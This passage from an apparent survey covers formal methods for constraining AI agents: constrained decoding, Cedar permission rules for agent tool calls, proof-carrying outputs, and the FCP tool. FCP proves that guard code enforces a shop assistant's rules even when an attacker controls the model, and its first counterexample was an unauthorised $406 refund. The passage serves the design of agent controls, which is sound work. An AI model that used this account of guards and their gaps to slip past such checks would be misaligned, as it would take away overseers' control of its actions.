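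Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, go further and show that enforcing a format can't lower accuracy if the prompt and reasoning stay the same and the right answer fits the format. Suppose a model's one-token answer has a 60% chance of being right, a 20% chance of being wrong and a 20% chance of being in an unusable form. Blocking the unusable tokens raises the chance of a right answer to 60/80, or 75%. Their experiments agreed, and also ruling out impossible answers, such as text where the answer must be a number, brought gains of up to 17.4%. The argument doesn't apply when the format restricts the reasoning. Very small models may still struggle, and *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that they can produce a wrong answer in a valid form.

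An agent should therefore reason in ordinary language and then write its plan in the checkable language. If it does, the format itself probably reduces a strong model's performance very little. CaMeL's performance losses come mostly from having to plan before reading the data.

### Cedar: a small language for permissions

Somebody also has to write the policy. Cedar, a language that Amazon released in 2023, is small enough for automatic provers to analyse. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule either permits or forbids some action by some user on some resource, and may add conditions. Two rules for Maya's agent might be:

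```
permit (principal, action == Action::"send_file", resource)
when   { context.recipient in resource.readers };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"send_file", resource)
when   { resource.confidential && context.outside_company };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids something overrides any that permit it. The language has no loops, regular expressions or way to call outside services. Every decision therefore finishes quickly, and a prover can check properties across all possible requests, such as whether a new version of a policy permits anything the old one refused.

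Amazon's engineers wrote a model of Cedar in Lean and proved, for example, that a rule forbidding a request always overrides any rule permitting it. The engine that customers use is written in Rust, and the engineers check it by comparing its results with the Lean model's on large numbers of random policies and requests. The proofs therefore apply only to the model, and testing is the only evidence that the Rust code behaves the same way.

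*Brain API* (2026) tried a still smaller language, in which rules could compare a value only with a constant. That language could express under a quarter of Cedar's published example policies, mostly because real permissions compare one variable value with another, such as a document's owner with the person asking for it.

Cedar's limits matter more for agents than for ordinary software. It evaluates each request without any record of earlier ones. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which covers translating an agent's written instructions into Cedar rules, identifies this as a problem for rules about the sequence of actions, such as "issue a refund only after checking the order". The software around Cedar could keep a record of earlier actions and send it with each request, but that software would then become part of the trusted base.

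Amazon's AgentCore service uses Cedar to check agents' tool calls, and lets customers describe their rules in English for a model to translate into Cedar. Cedar's validator compares the translation with a schema, which lists the application's actions, its types of users and resources, and their attributes. The validator will catch a misspelled attribute but not a rule that permits too much, so a person still has to read the translation.

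### Proofs about answers and about agents

Two proposals from 2026 extend these ideas beyond tool calls. *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes "proof-carrying output", in which an AI system attaches a proof to its answer. An authority first publishes a precise rule φ. The system receives inputs x, returns an answer y, and proves that φ(x, y) is true. For a tax return, x would be the signed documents, y the tax due, and φ the tax code. Before anyone acts on the answer, the user records a cryptographic commitment to it and its proof in a permanent ledger, so an auditor can later establish what the user relied on.

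Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax, driving rules and recommendations. They exclude ordinary prose because it has no precise rule to satisfy. They also don't try to establish that the inputs are genuine or that the rule φ is right, so a forged payslip would produce a valid proof of the wrong amount of tax.

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) presents the Formal Context Protocol, which can check an agent without predicting what its model will do. An agent consists of a language model and ordinary code that decides which of the model's requests to carry out. FCP assumes the model may output anything and tries to prove that the code still enforces each rule. If the proof succeeds, the rule will hold even when an attacker controls the model's entire output.

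The test case was a returns assistant for an online shop, with seven tools and eleven rules. A guard of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine rules that FCP could check. It broke the ninth because two instructions contradicted each other. The assistant must hand over at once when a customer presses the "Talk to a human" button, but it must also ask whether there is anything else before ending the conversation. With an ordinary agent loop, every rule depended on the model following it, and FCP's first counterexample was a $406 refund in the opening turn. In 18 trial conversations the guard never blocked anything the models proposed, so the restriction did not get in their way, though this was a small trial on one simple job.

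FCP also checks whether a formal rule means what its author intended. Two language models separately translate each instruction into logic, and the tool searches for a case where the two versions disagree. It then prompts the author about any such case. In tests on hardware designs, all 45 disagreements were real errors.

Agreement between translators was less reliable. One task described a gift card that may hold at most $500 and earns a $5 bonus when somebody loads $100 or more. The literal instructions allow a load of $495.01 on an empty card, and the bonus then takes the card over the limit. Both translators and all three models that wrote the code counted the bonus towards the limit, so FCP approved three programs that broke the literal rule. Shashank then added a third translator, told to try the interpretation that the others hadn't chosen, which removed the false approvals. With this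 step, an automated review of one gift-card program approved seven requirements and produced 24 questions for the author. An author who answers them as carelessly as people click "Allow" on permission prompts would undo much of the benefit.
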